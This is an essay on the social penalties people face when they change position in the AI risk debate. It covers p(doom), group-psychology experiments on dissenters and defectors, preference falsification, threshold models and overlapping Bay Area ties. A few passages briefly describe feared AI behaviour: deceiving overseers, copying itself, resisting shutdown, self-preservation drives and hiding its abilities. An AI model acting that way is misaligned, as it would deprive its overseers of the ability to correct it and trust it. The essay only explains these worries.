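# The social costs of changing sides on AI risk

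## The communities and what counts as changing sides

People have formed communities around their views on how dangerous artificial intelligence is, and a member who publicly changes position can lose friends, work or standing. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. The other side includes accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and a wider circle of techno-optimists, many of them technology investors, who see technology as mainly beneficial and oppose most restraints on it. Both sides are centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither has a membership list or a clear boundary.

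### The AI safety community

Much of this community grew out of two older movements. The rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. People in effective altruism (EA) try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them came to think that reducing AI risk was among the best. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in early 2024, linked that conclusion to the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, who argues that people alive now have duties to generations in the distant future. If countless people may live in the future, even a small chance that AI wipes out humanity becomes one of the most important problems. Many people in AI safety belong to neither movement and came to the field from machine learning or government.

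They worry most about losing control of AI. A sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out for systems much more capable than their makers. Members disagree a good deal about how likely this is and what to do about it. Some want to halt development, while others do safety research inside the companies that build the systems.

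Much of their shared life happens in a few places in Berkeley. One is Constellation, an office building that houses much of the area's AI safety work, according to *Open Thread 406* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog many rationalists read. Another is Lighthaven, a campus that opened in 2023. According to the forum page *Lighthaven*, Lightcone Infrastructure runs the campus and has hosted conferences there, as well as MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. Lightcone also owns LessWrong. The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

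### Accelerationists and techno-optimists

The online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dates from about May 2022, when four pseudonymous Twitter users published a newsletter. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer, is one of the movement's founders. Its supporters generally think the risk of extinction from AI is negligible, and that if it were real, many AIs competing in a free market would contain it better than a regulator could. They also argue that delaying AI would lead to deaths that faster science would prevent.

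The movement gathers mainly on X and draws much of its influence from venture capital firms. In 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their profiles, and that October Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" attacking those who would slow technology down. A techno-optimist can share e/acc's dislike of AI regulation without caring for its cosmic theories about energy and entropy.

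The two sides have more in common than their rhetoric suggests. The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on "effective altruism", and the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who criticize both, place them in a single family of ideologies. Zuckerman shares that criticism but still thought both sides sincerely believed that their choices could affect countless people. Members of the two sides also live in the same city and often work for the same employers, so a person can change sides without moving.

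The AI companies make it harder to say who is on which side. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a reputation for being more cautious than its rivals and employs many people from the AI safety community, but it also builds some of the most powerful AI in the world. Some members of the community see taking a job there as safety work, while others see it as joining the other side.

### How the split hardened after 2022

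Few outsiders had reason to follow this argument until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google and began warning about the technology. The same month, many leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Zuckerman described the episode as an apparent clash between "doomers" on the board and accelerationists. Much of the public took it for an internal company matter, according to Fortune (2026).

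By 2026 the two sides had election funds. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants lighter AI regulation, according to federal filings reported in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). In February Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the rival network. By June, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million, according to a radio report from WYSU (2026). The safety side was spending more at that point, with an election report in Fortune (2026) putting spending at nearly $28 million by "pro-safety" groups and $22 million by "pro-innovation" ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that industry-backed committees had taken up "doomers" as a label for the whole AI safety community.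 With this much money in the campaigns, a prominent person who changes position gives one side a talking point that the other side loses.

In September 2026 the argument reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The public had turned against data centres that spring, whereas it had no settled grievance against AI when Hinton spoke in 2023, so neither man's experience is a good guide to the other's.

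### How much of the field the two camps describe

Name-calling was common well before that. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) remarked that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". The paper's survey did not measure this.

The survey measured belief and familiarity among 111 AI experts. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving one, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge.

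These clusters resemble the two camps, but the respondents were much less polarised than the camps. When Field asked how soon to build AI that does science better than the best human scientists, 23% chose "as fast as possible" and 7% chose "never". The other 70% wanted something in between, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clustering is also only weak evidence of conformity, because the beliefs are logically connected, and anyone who thinks AI is a tool has good reason to think it can be switched off.

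Many respondents barely knew the safety arguments. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AIs with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

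Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but the correlations are modest, with none of the main ones stronger than 0.30, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also randomly assigned respondents short texts to read, which produced no statistically clear change in their views. The sample is limited because about one person in ten replied, only ten respondents were safety researchers, and sceptics may have ignored the email. Still, a large part of the profession seems to belong to neither community. Any pressure the communities exert falls mostly on a small and well-connected minority.

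### p(doom) and why a number became a badge

People in that minority often sum up their position as a p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The expression began as a rationalist in-joke around 2009 and spread widely in 2023. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected a range of estimates. The highest was 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the lowest came from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who rates the danger well below that of nuclear war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was 14.4% and the median 5%. Hinton, who usually says 10% to 20%, calls such figures a gut feeling.

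People who estimate the probability of "doom" disagree about whether it includes a future in which humanity survives but loses control, and about how many years the estimate covers. Two people who both expect AI to take control and leave humans alive could honestly answer 90% and 5%. The number can also be either a person's independent impression or an estimate adjusted for other people's opinions, and this ambiguity matters more for questions of social pressure. In 2024 Hinton sincerely gave both, putting his independent impression above 50% and his adjusted estimate at 10% to 20%. A person's stated number can therefore drift toward their friends' numbers without any argument having changed their mind.

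Among people who work in AI, asking for someone's p-doom has become small talk. Levin, in *The doom scale*, describes a party at a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all work in tech, where "So what's your p-doom?" came up soon after the conversation began. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a critique of the practice, says that everyone in the AI world has a number and that some people use the term to show they belong. It mainly objects that the estimate can't be tested. Someone who says 30% faces no such penalty as the money a bookmaker loses by mispricing a race, whatever happens.

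If that objection is right and events cannot show whether the number is wrong, a speaker gets feedback only from listeners. Inside the AI safety community the number also affects funding, since Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities of this kind to weigh AI risk against causes such as global health. A member who drops from 30% to 1% implicitly questions why Open Philanthropy's budget should pay colleagues' salaries.

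Defenders of p(doom) reply that even a rough figure separates people who think catastrophe is a real possibility from people who put it at one in a thousand, and that this gap often leads to disagreements about policy. They also point out that researchers who only call the risk "high" may privately mean that everyone will probably die, and that asking for a number reveals this. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but they do not make the answer any easier to revise in front of friends.

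### Three ways of moving

A person can decide that catastrophe is more or less likely than they used to say. They can change their policy position, for instance by giving up support for a halt to AI development. Or they can change what they work on, by leaving, joining or founding an AI company.

These vary independently more often than the labels suggest. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. The two men broadly agreed about the danger, but only Coxon had quit. Policy views can also change on their own. Someone whose p(doom) stays at 20% might stop supporting a halt after concluding that less careful developers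 would ignore it.

People dissent when they publicly state a changed estimate or policy position that departs from the view that unites their community. They defect when they act for what the community sees as the other side, which usually involves a change of work. Who counts as a defector depends on who is judging. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the best hope for safe AI would say Coxon abandoned the effort, while someone who wants the companies to stop would say he joined their side. Later sections compare reactions to changes of estimate, policy and work.

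### What a person can lose

A social cost is what someone loses through other people's reactions. The examples below for reputation and money come from September 2026, and the others are illustrations.

- Friendship: a researcher takes a job at a company that old friends consider reckless, and the dinner invitations stop.
- Reputation: after Hubinger backed Coxon, many commentators treated the statement as a blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon had already denied that such warnings were a marketing stunt, and Hubinger insisted that the belief was sincere.
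- Work: a manager at one of the few organisations in a specialty reads an applicant's essay on why AI risk is overblown and hires someone else.
- Money: Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.
- Housing: a tenant in a shared house falls out with the other residents over AI and has to find a new place.
- Psychological strain: someone who no longer believes what their colleagues believe spends months hiding it and sleeps badly.

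The shares Coxon lost are a borderline case, because the vesting schedule applies to anyone who leaves early, whether or not anyone disapproves of them. Public moves can also bring rewards, such as an audience of 110 million, which few researchers ever get.

### What testimony can and cannot establish

Most of the evidence about these costs is testimony from people describing what happened to them or what they think others are hiding. In a typical example, a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He was in a position to hear such things, but he named nobody in that passage and gave no count. An executive might also soften a public statement because of investors or lawyers, without considering what peers would say. The quotation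 is some evidence that private and public views differ, but much weaker evidence about why they differ.

People who stayed silent are a worse problem because they leave no record. If people expect speaking to hurt them enough, nobody speaks, so a community with very strong pressure could show fewer public disputes than a relaxed one. But the written accounts probably contain too many painful exits, because people who changed their minds and found that nobody cared have no story to publish.

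People are penalized for a view when holding it loses them something that did not depend on the argument, such as a friendship, a place to live or a fair hearing for their next paper. Strong criticism of the view is not in itself a penalty. Anyone who announces that AI risk is negligible, or that it is overwhelming, should expect people to say that the argument is bad, and a community that cares about the subject would be failing at its job if they didn't. Even when someone does lose something more, the cause can be unclear. A funder may turn down a dissenter's proposal because of the dissent or because the proposal was weak, and the applicant can rarely tell which.

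## Why groups judge their own dissenters harshly

In experiments, psychologists can isolate part of the reaction to a dissenter by keeping the behaviour the same and changing only whether the dissenter belongs to the participant's own group. None of the experiments described here involved people who work on AI. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers judging strangers. The results suggest how rejection might work in AI communities, but not how common or severe it is there.

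### The black sheep effect

People usually favour members of their own group, even when an experimenter has formed the groups by shirt colour. The black sheep effect is an exception in which people tend to rate a member who breaks one of the group's norms lower than an outsider who does the same thing. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens described the effect in 1988 after studying Belgian students. The students also favoured other Belgians over Moroccans more strongly when judging people who went to university parties, which Belgian students in particular valued, than when judging people who lent out course notes, which both groups valued. Group membership seems to affect such judgments most when the norm is specific to the group.

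The usual explanation is that people draw part of their self-image from their groups, so a member who behaves badly reflects on the rest, and judging that member harshly puts some distance between them. Members also rely on shared norms to know what is right, and an insider who breaks a norm makes it look less certain. A safety researcher is therefore less unsettled by an economist who has always thought AI risk negligible than by a colleague who spent five years reading the same papers and then came to agree with the economist. That reaction may be partly reasonable, because an informed person's change of mind is better evidence than an outsider's habitual doubt. But that would be a reason to listen more carefully, and it doesn't justify thinking worse of the colleague's character.

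Even a slight group tie can produce the effect. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) had students play a guessing game with two identical robots. They told the students that one robot ran on software from psychologists at their own university and the other on software from engineers in South Africa. In the main experiment, the 72 participants viewed a disagreeable robot from their own side less favourably than an equally disagreeable one from the other side.

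### Leaving a group and joining its rival

Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues (2014), in *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition*, studied members who change sides. In their first experiment, they randomly labelled 45 university students "spherical" or "squared" viewers, but told them the labels reflected their taste in paintings. Each student then watched four people in a chat room try to solve a logic puzzle. Near the end, one of the four announced they were leaving to work with the competing group, while another said they would stay.

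The students rated both people from 1 to 7 on traits such as likeable, loyal and selfish, with higher scores being more favourable. Defectors averaged 3.13 if they came from the student's own group and 3.66 if they came from the other group. People who stayed averaged 5.38 in the student's own group and 4.51 in the other. Defectors therefore scored 2.25 points lower than those who stayed in the student's own group, compared with 0.85 points lower in the other group.

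This left open whether the students minded losing a member or the rival gaining one. Two further experiments added members who left without joining another group. One repeated the chat-room experiment with participants in India. The other asked Americans to name a real group they cared about and its long-term rival, and they chose sports teams, hobby clubs, employers, universities and political parties. They then imagined a member leaving a few days before a decisive contest with that rival.

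| Person rated | Chat room, 75 people in India | Real groups, about 71 people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Own member who leaves | 3.97 | 4.73 |
| Own member who joins the rival | 3.22 | 3.26 |
| Outsider who leaves their group | 3.53 | 4.15 |
| Outsider who joins the rater's group | 3.84 | 4.56 |

In both experiments, participants gave their lowest ratings to members of their own group who defected to the rival. They rated people who merely left about the same whichever group they came from, so the black sheep effect appeared only for members who joined the rival. Participants still rated members who left well below those who stayed, who scored 5.61 and 5.89 in the same conditions.

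Participants did not rate outsiders who joined their side clearly better than outsiders who only left the other side. If the same is true of AI risk, a person who changes sides could lose old friends without gaining much trust from new ones.

The samples were small, with fewer than 20 people in each condition of the later experiments, although the pattern appeared in three separate set-ups. A larger limitation here is that everyone who behaved disloyally also left the group. Travaglino and colleagues did not test how people judge a member who stays, keeps working and says in public that the group is wrong, which is the usual position of a dissenter on AI risk.

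### From a low rating to a real penalty

A poor rating does its target no harm unless somebody acts on it. *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (Rullo, Presaghi and Livi, 2015) measured both judgment and action. In the study, 49 students played a reaction game in which the winner of each round chose how loud a noise the loser would hear. The experimenter asked everyone to avoid the loudest settings, 8 to 10. A computer secretly played all the opponents, and one of them broke this rule. About half the students believed the rule-breaker studied the same subject as they did, and the others believed he or she studied a different one.

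The students judged the rule-breaker from their own subject more harshly than the outsider, with average scores of 7.7 and 6.8 on a scale where higher meant worse. But they did not send their fellow student louder noise. The average setting was 5.25, against 5.50 for the outsider. Loud retaliation would itself have broken the rule, which may be why the students held back. An AI researcher who thinks badly of a former ally might likewise consider it unprofessional to act on that feeling.

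A much larger pair of experiments, reported in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite of a black sheep effect. In total, 1,667 people played a game about dividing a dollar. The first experiment sorted players into "Team Cat" and "Team Owl", and the second used their real political positions. Some players could raise or cut the pay of the person who had divided the money, while others could only choose whether to play with that person again.

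Players punished outsiders more than members of their own group, taking an average of about three cents from outsiders and one cent from teammates in the first experiment. But group membership made no detectable difference to whether players dropped a partner. Dropping a partner resembles the social consequences of changing sides on AI risk more closely than taking money does, since Loustau and colleagues give ended friendships, lost jobs and broken-up shared homes as everyday examples of it.

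The two sets of results are compatible. A greedy split in the dollar game wronged one player and had nothing to do with either team, whereas joining a rival or breaking the group's norm is an offence against the group. Loustau and colleagues note that people often punish their own members more in such cases. So friends might be more lenient with a safety researcher who behaves badly in some ordinary way than they would be with a stranger, but stop being lenient if the researcher does something that looks like a betrayal of the cause.

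### What makes rejection stronger

Groups may judge dissenters more harshly when they are in conflict with a rival group. In the experiment with real groups, participants who disliked the rival more rated the disloyal person lower and saw that person as breaking the rules more. Their feelings about their own group added nothing to the prediction. This is a correlation, so it can't establish that the hostility caused the harshness. The two AI camps are rivals of this kind, and by 2026 they were paying for opposing election campaigns.

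Groups that feel insecure about their standing also reject dissenters more readily. Both AI camps could plausibly feel this way. Outsiders long treated the safety community's worries as science fiction, and most of the public distrusts the fast AI development that accelerationists favor. Nobody has measured this insecurity, though, and even a secure group may react strongly to someone whose actions it considers dangerous.

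People judge someone more harshly when their motive looks selfish. In the dollar game, the person dividing the money chose between a fairer gamble and a greedier one, and either could produce an unequal split. When the split was unequal, players took an average of 14 cents from someone who had chosen the greedy gamble and 5 cents from someone who had chosen the fair one. Because AI companies pay far more than most nonprofits, a safety researcher who joins an AI company can easily look greedy, but the salary doesn't show whether they sincerely changed their mind. It is harder to accuse someone of greed when they give up money by moving, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his shares had vested.

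The evidence on commitment to the group is less consistent. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review by Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), lists strong identification with the group and a threat to its reputation among the conditions that make the black sheep effect strongest. But neither Travaglino and colleagues nor Rullo and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly judged deviants more harshly. Most of Travaglino's participants identified strongly, which may have left too little variation to detect a difference.

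Decety and colleagues also argue that people who hold a moral belief as an absolute truth become less willing to compromise or to look for information that might correct them. Members of both AI camps think that lives depend on who is right, so either camp could come to treat a factual disagreement as a moral failing.

### Dissenters who consider themselves loyal

People who break with their group often believe they are serving it. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) followed 89 Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election, along with 340 Republicans who supported Donald Trump and 294 Democrats. They surveyed them six weeks before, one week before and two weeks after the vote.

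Trump's supporters felt cold towards the Republicans for Harris. They rated these dissidents as badly as they rated Democrats, but no worse. The two ratings were within about three points of each other on a scale from −100 to 100, a difference too small to be statistically clear. This is not a strict test of the black sheep effect, because a Republican who votes for Harris is breaking their party's norm, while a Democrat who does so is following theirs.

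The dissidents rated themselves as much more loyal to the party than Trump's supporters rated them, by more than two points on a six-point scale, and as much more Republican, by about 41 points out of 100. They still valued loyalty, since they too felt warmer towards people they considered loyal. Loustau and Young conclude that the dissidents kept a good opinion of themselves by interpreting loyalty as faithfulness to the party's deeper principles. The researchers did not ask the dissidents directly how they reasoned, so this is an interpretation.

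The link between perceived loyalty and warmth also comes partly from the wording of the questions, which asked whether the dissidents were "traitors". Anyone who agrees is unlikely to report warm feelings. Trump's supporters felt warmer towards dissidents whom they expected to support Republicans in future, which is more telling because it means their judgment depended partly on what they thought the dissidents would do next.

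Six weeks before the election, Republicans on both sides felt warmer towards dissidents who seemed to put country before party. One week before, they felt colder towards such dissidents, and after the election this perception was no longer linked to their feelings. This suggests that people can admire principled disagreement in a calm period and resent it during a contest, but the changes over time should be treated with some caution because the group of dissidents had shrunk to 43 by the last survey.

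The disagreement over whether a job at Anthropic counts as safety work has the same form, since both sides appeal to the goal of reducing AI risk. Neither a new recruit's sincerity nor a former colleague's anger would show whether taking the job helps.

### Punishing free-riders, whether or not they are unusual

People who reject a disloyal member may dislike anyone who acts differently from the group, or they may dislike people who take advantage of others. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (Bone, Silva and Raihani, 2014) describes a game designed to separate these explanations. The "defectors" in this game were free-riders, who profit from other people's contributions without contributing, and nobody joined a rival.

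Four players each had a token to invest publicly or privately. Investing it publicly earned 20 cents for each of the four players, while investing it privately earned 30 cents for that player alone. If all four contributed publicly, each made 80 cents, and if nobody did, each made 30. If three contributed and one didn't, the free-rider made 90 cents and the contributors made 60 each.

A fifth person watched and could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from any of the players. Some of the 210 observers saw a group with one free-rider and three contributors, and others saw three free-riders and one contributor. The fee was the same however many players the observer punished. In most earlier games, punishing three people cost more than punishing one, which alone could explain why players didn't punish an offence when it was common.

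With the price held constant, being unusual did not make people more likely to be punished. Observers punished 36% of free-riders both when free-riding was rare and when it was common. They punished 1% of contributors who were the odd one out and 2% of those in the majority. They wanted to avoid more than 80% of the free-riders in later games, whether or not free-riding was common.

This helps distinguish dissent from defection. A safety researcher who lowers their p(doom) to 1% and keeps doing useful work is roughly like the lone contributor, unusual but not free-riding on anyone. A researcher who uses grants, training and confidential advice from the safety community to start a capabilities company looks more like the free-rider, at least to critics. If people in AI reacted as these observers did, they would leave the first researcher alone and penalize the second.

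Real communities may not divide the cases so neatly. The observers were outside the group, and Bone and colleagues suggest that fellow members, who compete with one another for status, might be more inclined to punish an unusual contributor. Members may also believe that an opinion itself does harm. A well-known researcher who says the danger is small could make a new safety law harder to pass, and a colleague who worked on that law could feel wronged even though the researcher had promised nothing.

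One way to tell whether someone is being blamed for breaking an obligation or for changing their mind is to ask whether the complaint would still stand if their views had stayed the same. Leaking a confidential document is a breach whatever the leaker thinks about extinction risk. If the only complaint is that a former ally now gives a lower estimate of that risk, they have broken no obligation. The accusations of betrayal around Mechanize, an AI start-up, are harder to judge because the people involved disagree about what the founders owed to anyone.

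### Saying what the group wants to hear

Someone who expects a hostile reaction can avoid it by misstating their view. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this preference falsification and used it to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Many Iranians had hidden their opposition, so nobody could see how many opponents the Shah had.

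Kuran separates a person's private preference, *x*, from the preference they express in public, *y*. Both lie between 0, full support for the government, and 1, full support for the opposition. The person chooses *y* to get the largest total from two sources:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the benefit to the person's reputation, which grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when *y* equals *x* and falls as the two move apart.

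Suppose someone privately disagrees with the majority. Agreeing in public would add 5 points to their reputation, dissenting would add 2, and lying would take 2 points from their self-respect. They hide their view, because agreeing gains them 3 more points of reputation than dissenting and loses them only 2 of self-respect. If more people begin to dissent and the gap in reputation shrinks from 3 to 1, the same person speaks up, although their private opinion hasn't changed. People who find lying more painful speak up earlier, which is why some stay honest when honesty is dangerous.

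Kuran assumed that one ordinary person's words have almost no effect on the outcome, so his model leaves that effect out. The assumption fits a shopkeeper in Tehran better than a prominent AI researcher, whose resignation millions of people may hear about. Unlike the citizens in Kuran's model, a researcher may believe that speaking could prevent a catastrophe, which is a reason to accept a loss of reputation. The model also gives no reputational reward to someone who supports neither side, a simplification Kuran called extreme.

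Someone who adjusts their estimate for other people's opinions, as Hinton did to reach his lower figure, is still being sincere if they would give the same number on a secret ballot. Testimony about pressure to hold high estimates may describe this kind of adjustment rather than falsification.

The theory is also easy to abuse. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, argues that people who hid their opposition misled even one another about the chances of an uprising. Because hidden opposition looks like contentment from outside, an activist in either AI camp can claim that most of the other side secretly agrees with them, and silence alone can't confirm or refute the claim.

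### How one cautious member can silence a group

The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens when each person waits for others to go first in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to ten members of a community who all privately doubt its official view.

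Suppose their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The member with threshold 0 will speak even if nobody else has. The member with threshold 1 then speaks too. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the member with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have said what they think.

If the second member's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first member speaks, but no one follows, because every other member is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers falls from ten to one.

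In each round, a member speaks if their threshold is no higher than the number who spoke in the previous round. The process stops when the number of speakers no longer changes, which happens at ten in the original group and at one in the altered group.

Nine of the ten members are identical in the two groups, and all ten hold the same private doubts in both, but an outsider would probably mistake the first group for an open-minded one and the second for a conformist community with one eccentric. Granovetter warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". In the AI communities, a lone public dissenter may therefore have no silent sympathizers or a great many, and a sudden run of public conversions need not follow from any new argument.

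Thresholds depend on what a person has to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait longer before joining a strike than teachers with it, and a junior researcher on a one-year grant may similarly wait longer to voice doubts than someone with savings and a permanent post. A member who would speak after two others also needs to know that those two have spoken, so a doubt voiced at a private dinner in Berkeley won't encourage a like-minded researcher in London.

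The worked example is probably more fragile than real groups, because everyone in it follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people sometimes act a little before their threshold, or fail to act after it. Even a small amount of this randomness removed most of the unpredictability. By their formula, at the lower of their two noise levels, a member of the ten who needs two speakers but sees only one still has about a 12% chance of speaking in any round, so someone would probably restart the chain before long. Randomness had a stronger effect in larger groups, so one missing voice may matter more in a small research team than across the whole AI safety community.

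Neither version of the model contains any data about AI. To apply it, a researcher would need to know what members privately think and how many others would have to speak up before they did, and public posts don't show either. Kuran defines private opinion as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, which suggests a way to measure it. A researcher could ask a random half of a community for signed estimates of AI risk and the other half for anonymous ones. If the signed estimates were closer to the community's usual view, that would be fairly good evidence of preference falsification. If the two sets matched, the members who stay silent in public would probably not be hiding much disagreement.

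## Shared homes, relationships and jobs in the Bay Area safety community

In Kuran's model, people hide their views when they expect speaking openly to hurt them more than lying does. For a member of the AI safety community, the harm from speaking openly depends partly on overlapping ties, where the same people are each other's friends, colleagues, housemates, partners or funders. Such ties are common among rationalists and effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

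### How the ties came to overlap

Ruiz and You (2024), in *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, trace San Francisco's group houses to very high rents and a stock of old Victorian mansions with many bedrooms and large common rooms. Many very young startup founders also moved to the city during the 2010s and couldn't afford to live alone or didn't want to. Rationalists are only part of this wider scene of tech workers and communal living. In some houses, a newcomer sublets for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether to offer a permanent place, so getting a permanent room depends on being liked.

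Rationalists also shared homes because they thought they were working together on something enormously important. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) describes Benton House, the first rationalist group house, whose purpose was to recruit talented young rationalists. Brennan is also a rationalist, and interviewees for the article included Brennan's former partners, former clients and the father of Brennan's child's best friend.

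Jobs also brought the same people together. A growing number of newcomers to AI safety have no connection to effective altruism or related ideas, but according to *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (2023), an account of research on the field, they still have to go through institutions that the existing community has shaped.

People in the community also talk about work at social gatherings. *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) describes one at a Berkeley home where a graduate student and a programmer who had left OpenAI for a safety nonprofit debated whether an AI could hide its abilities. A remark made at such a gathering can easily reach a colleague or a grantmaker, because one may be in the room.

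Romantic relationships also connect people in the community. *Polyamory and dating in the EA community*, an anonymous post by a woman in the Bay Area, warns members that someone they date may become their employer, employee or grantmaker within a few years, since new projects start often and people change roles quickly. Polyamory, in which people openly have more than one partner, creates more of these ties. The author had heard that perhaps 60% of effective altruists in the Bay Area were polyamorous, while a former EA data scientist told TIME in 2023 that about 30% of the whole movement was. Both numbers are guesses. The author and her partner had agreed not to date each other's close colleagues.

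### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented example involves Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old (Open Philanthropy 2017). This was far more than it had given anyone else working on AI risk. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit the office about once a week.

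Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work the grant funded. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that a funder with a seat on the board could encourage safety research. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant in response.

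The announcement had a short section near the end headed "Relationship disclosures". Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

The advisory role matters because Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable organisations to work with. It didn't name those advisers, so the announcement doesn't establish that Amodei or Christiano assessed their own employer. Open Philanthropy also discussed the grant with other safety organisations and AI labs. It counted the existing informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate.

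If Amodei had come to think the grant was a mistake, saying so would have meant contradicting his employer, an organisation he advised, and a housemate who was about to become his brother-in-law. Karnofsky would have faced a similar problem if he had decided that OpenAI was dangerous. The disclosure is not evidence that either man held back an opinion. The Amodeis later broke with OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a decision that safety advocates still argue about, but they left as part of a group and so kept some of their ties.

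Readers know about these relationships only because Open Philanthropy published them. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally left such details out of grant announcements from August 2017 onwards. It also removed most of the older disclosures from its website, saying that some had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. Staff still had to disclose relationships internally. As a result, outsiders can't tell from the public record how unusual the OpenAI grant was.

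### One circle or four

In an example with invented numbers, two people each have a job, a home, a partner and a group of friends. The first person has each of these in a separate social circle, while the second has all four in the AI safety community. The example assumes that a circle has a 10% chance of turning against a member who dissents in it, and that the member then loses every tie there.

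Suppose that dissenting at work carries a 10% chance of losing one's job. Someone whose home, partner and friends are outside the safety community risks only the job, while someone who found all of them through the community has a 10% chance of losing them along with the job.

Suppose both people dissent in a public post that everyone they know will read. Each of the first person's circles decides separately how to react, and each has the same 10% chance of turning against that person.

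| | Four separate circles | One shared circle |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ties lost | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 34% | 10% |
| Chance of losing all four | 0.01% | 10% |

Both people lose the same amount on average. The first person is more likely to lose something, but will almost certainly still have somewhere to live and someone to talk to while they replace it. If things go badly, the second person loses those too. Even this comparison overstates the first person's risk, because a landlord or a running club with no interest in AI is unlikely to care about anyone's p(doom).

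Overlap can therefore silence someone without changing what they believe. In the earlier example of Kuran's model, lying lowered a person's self-respect by 2 points. If each tie at risk counts as 1 point of expected loss, that person speaks when one tie is at risk but keeps quiet when all four are.

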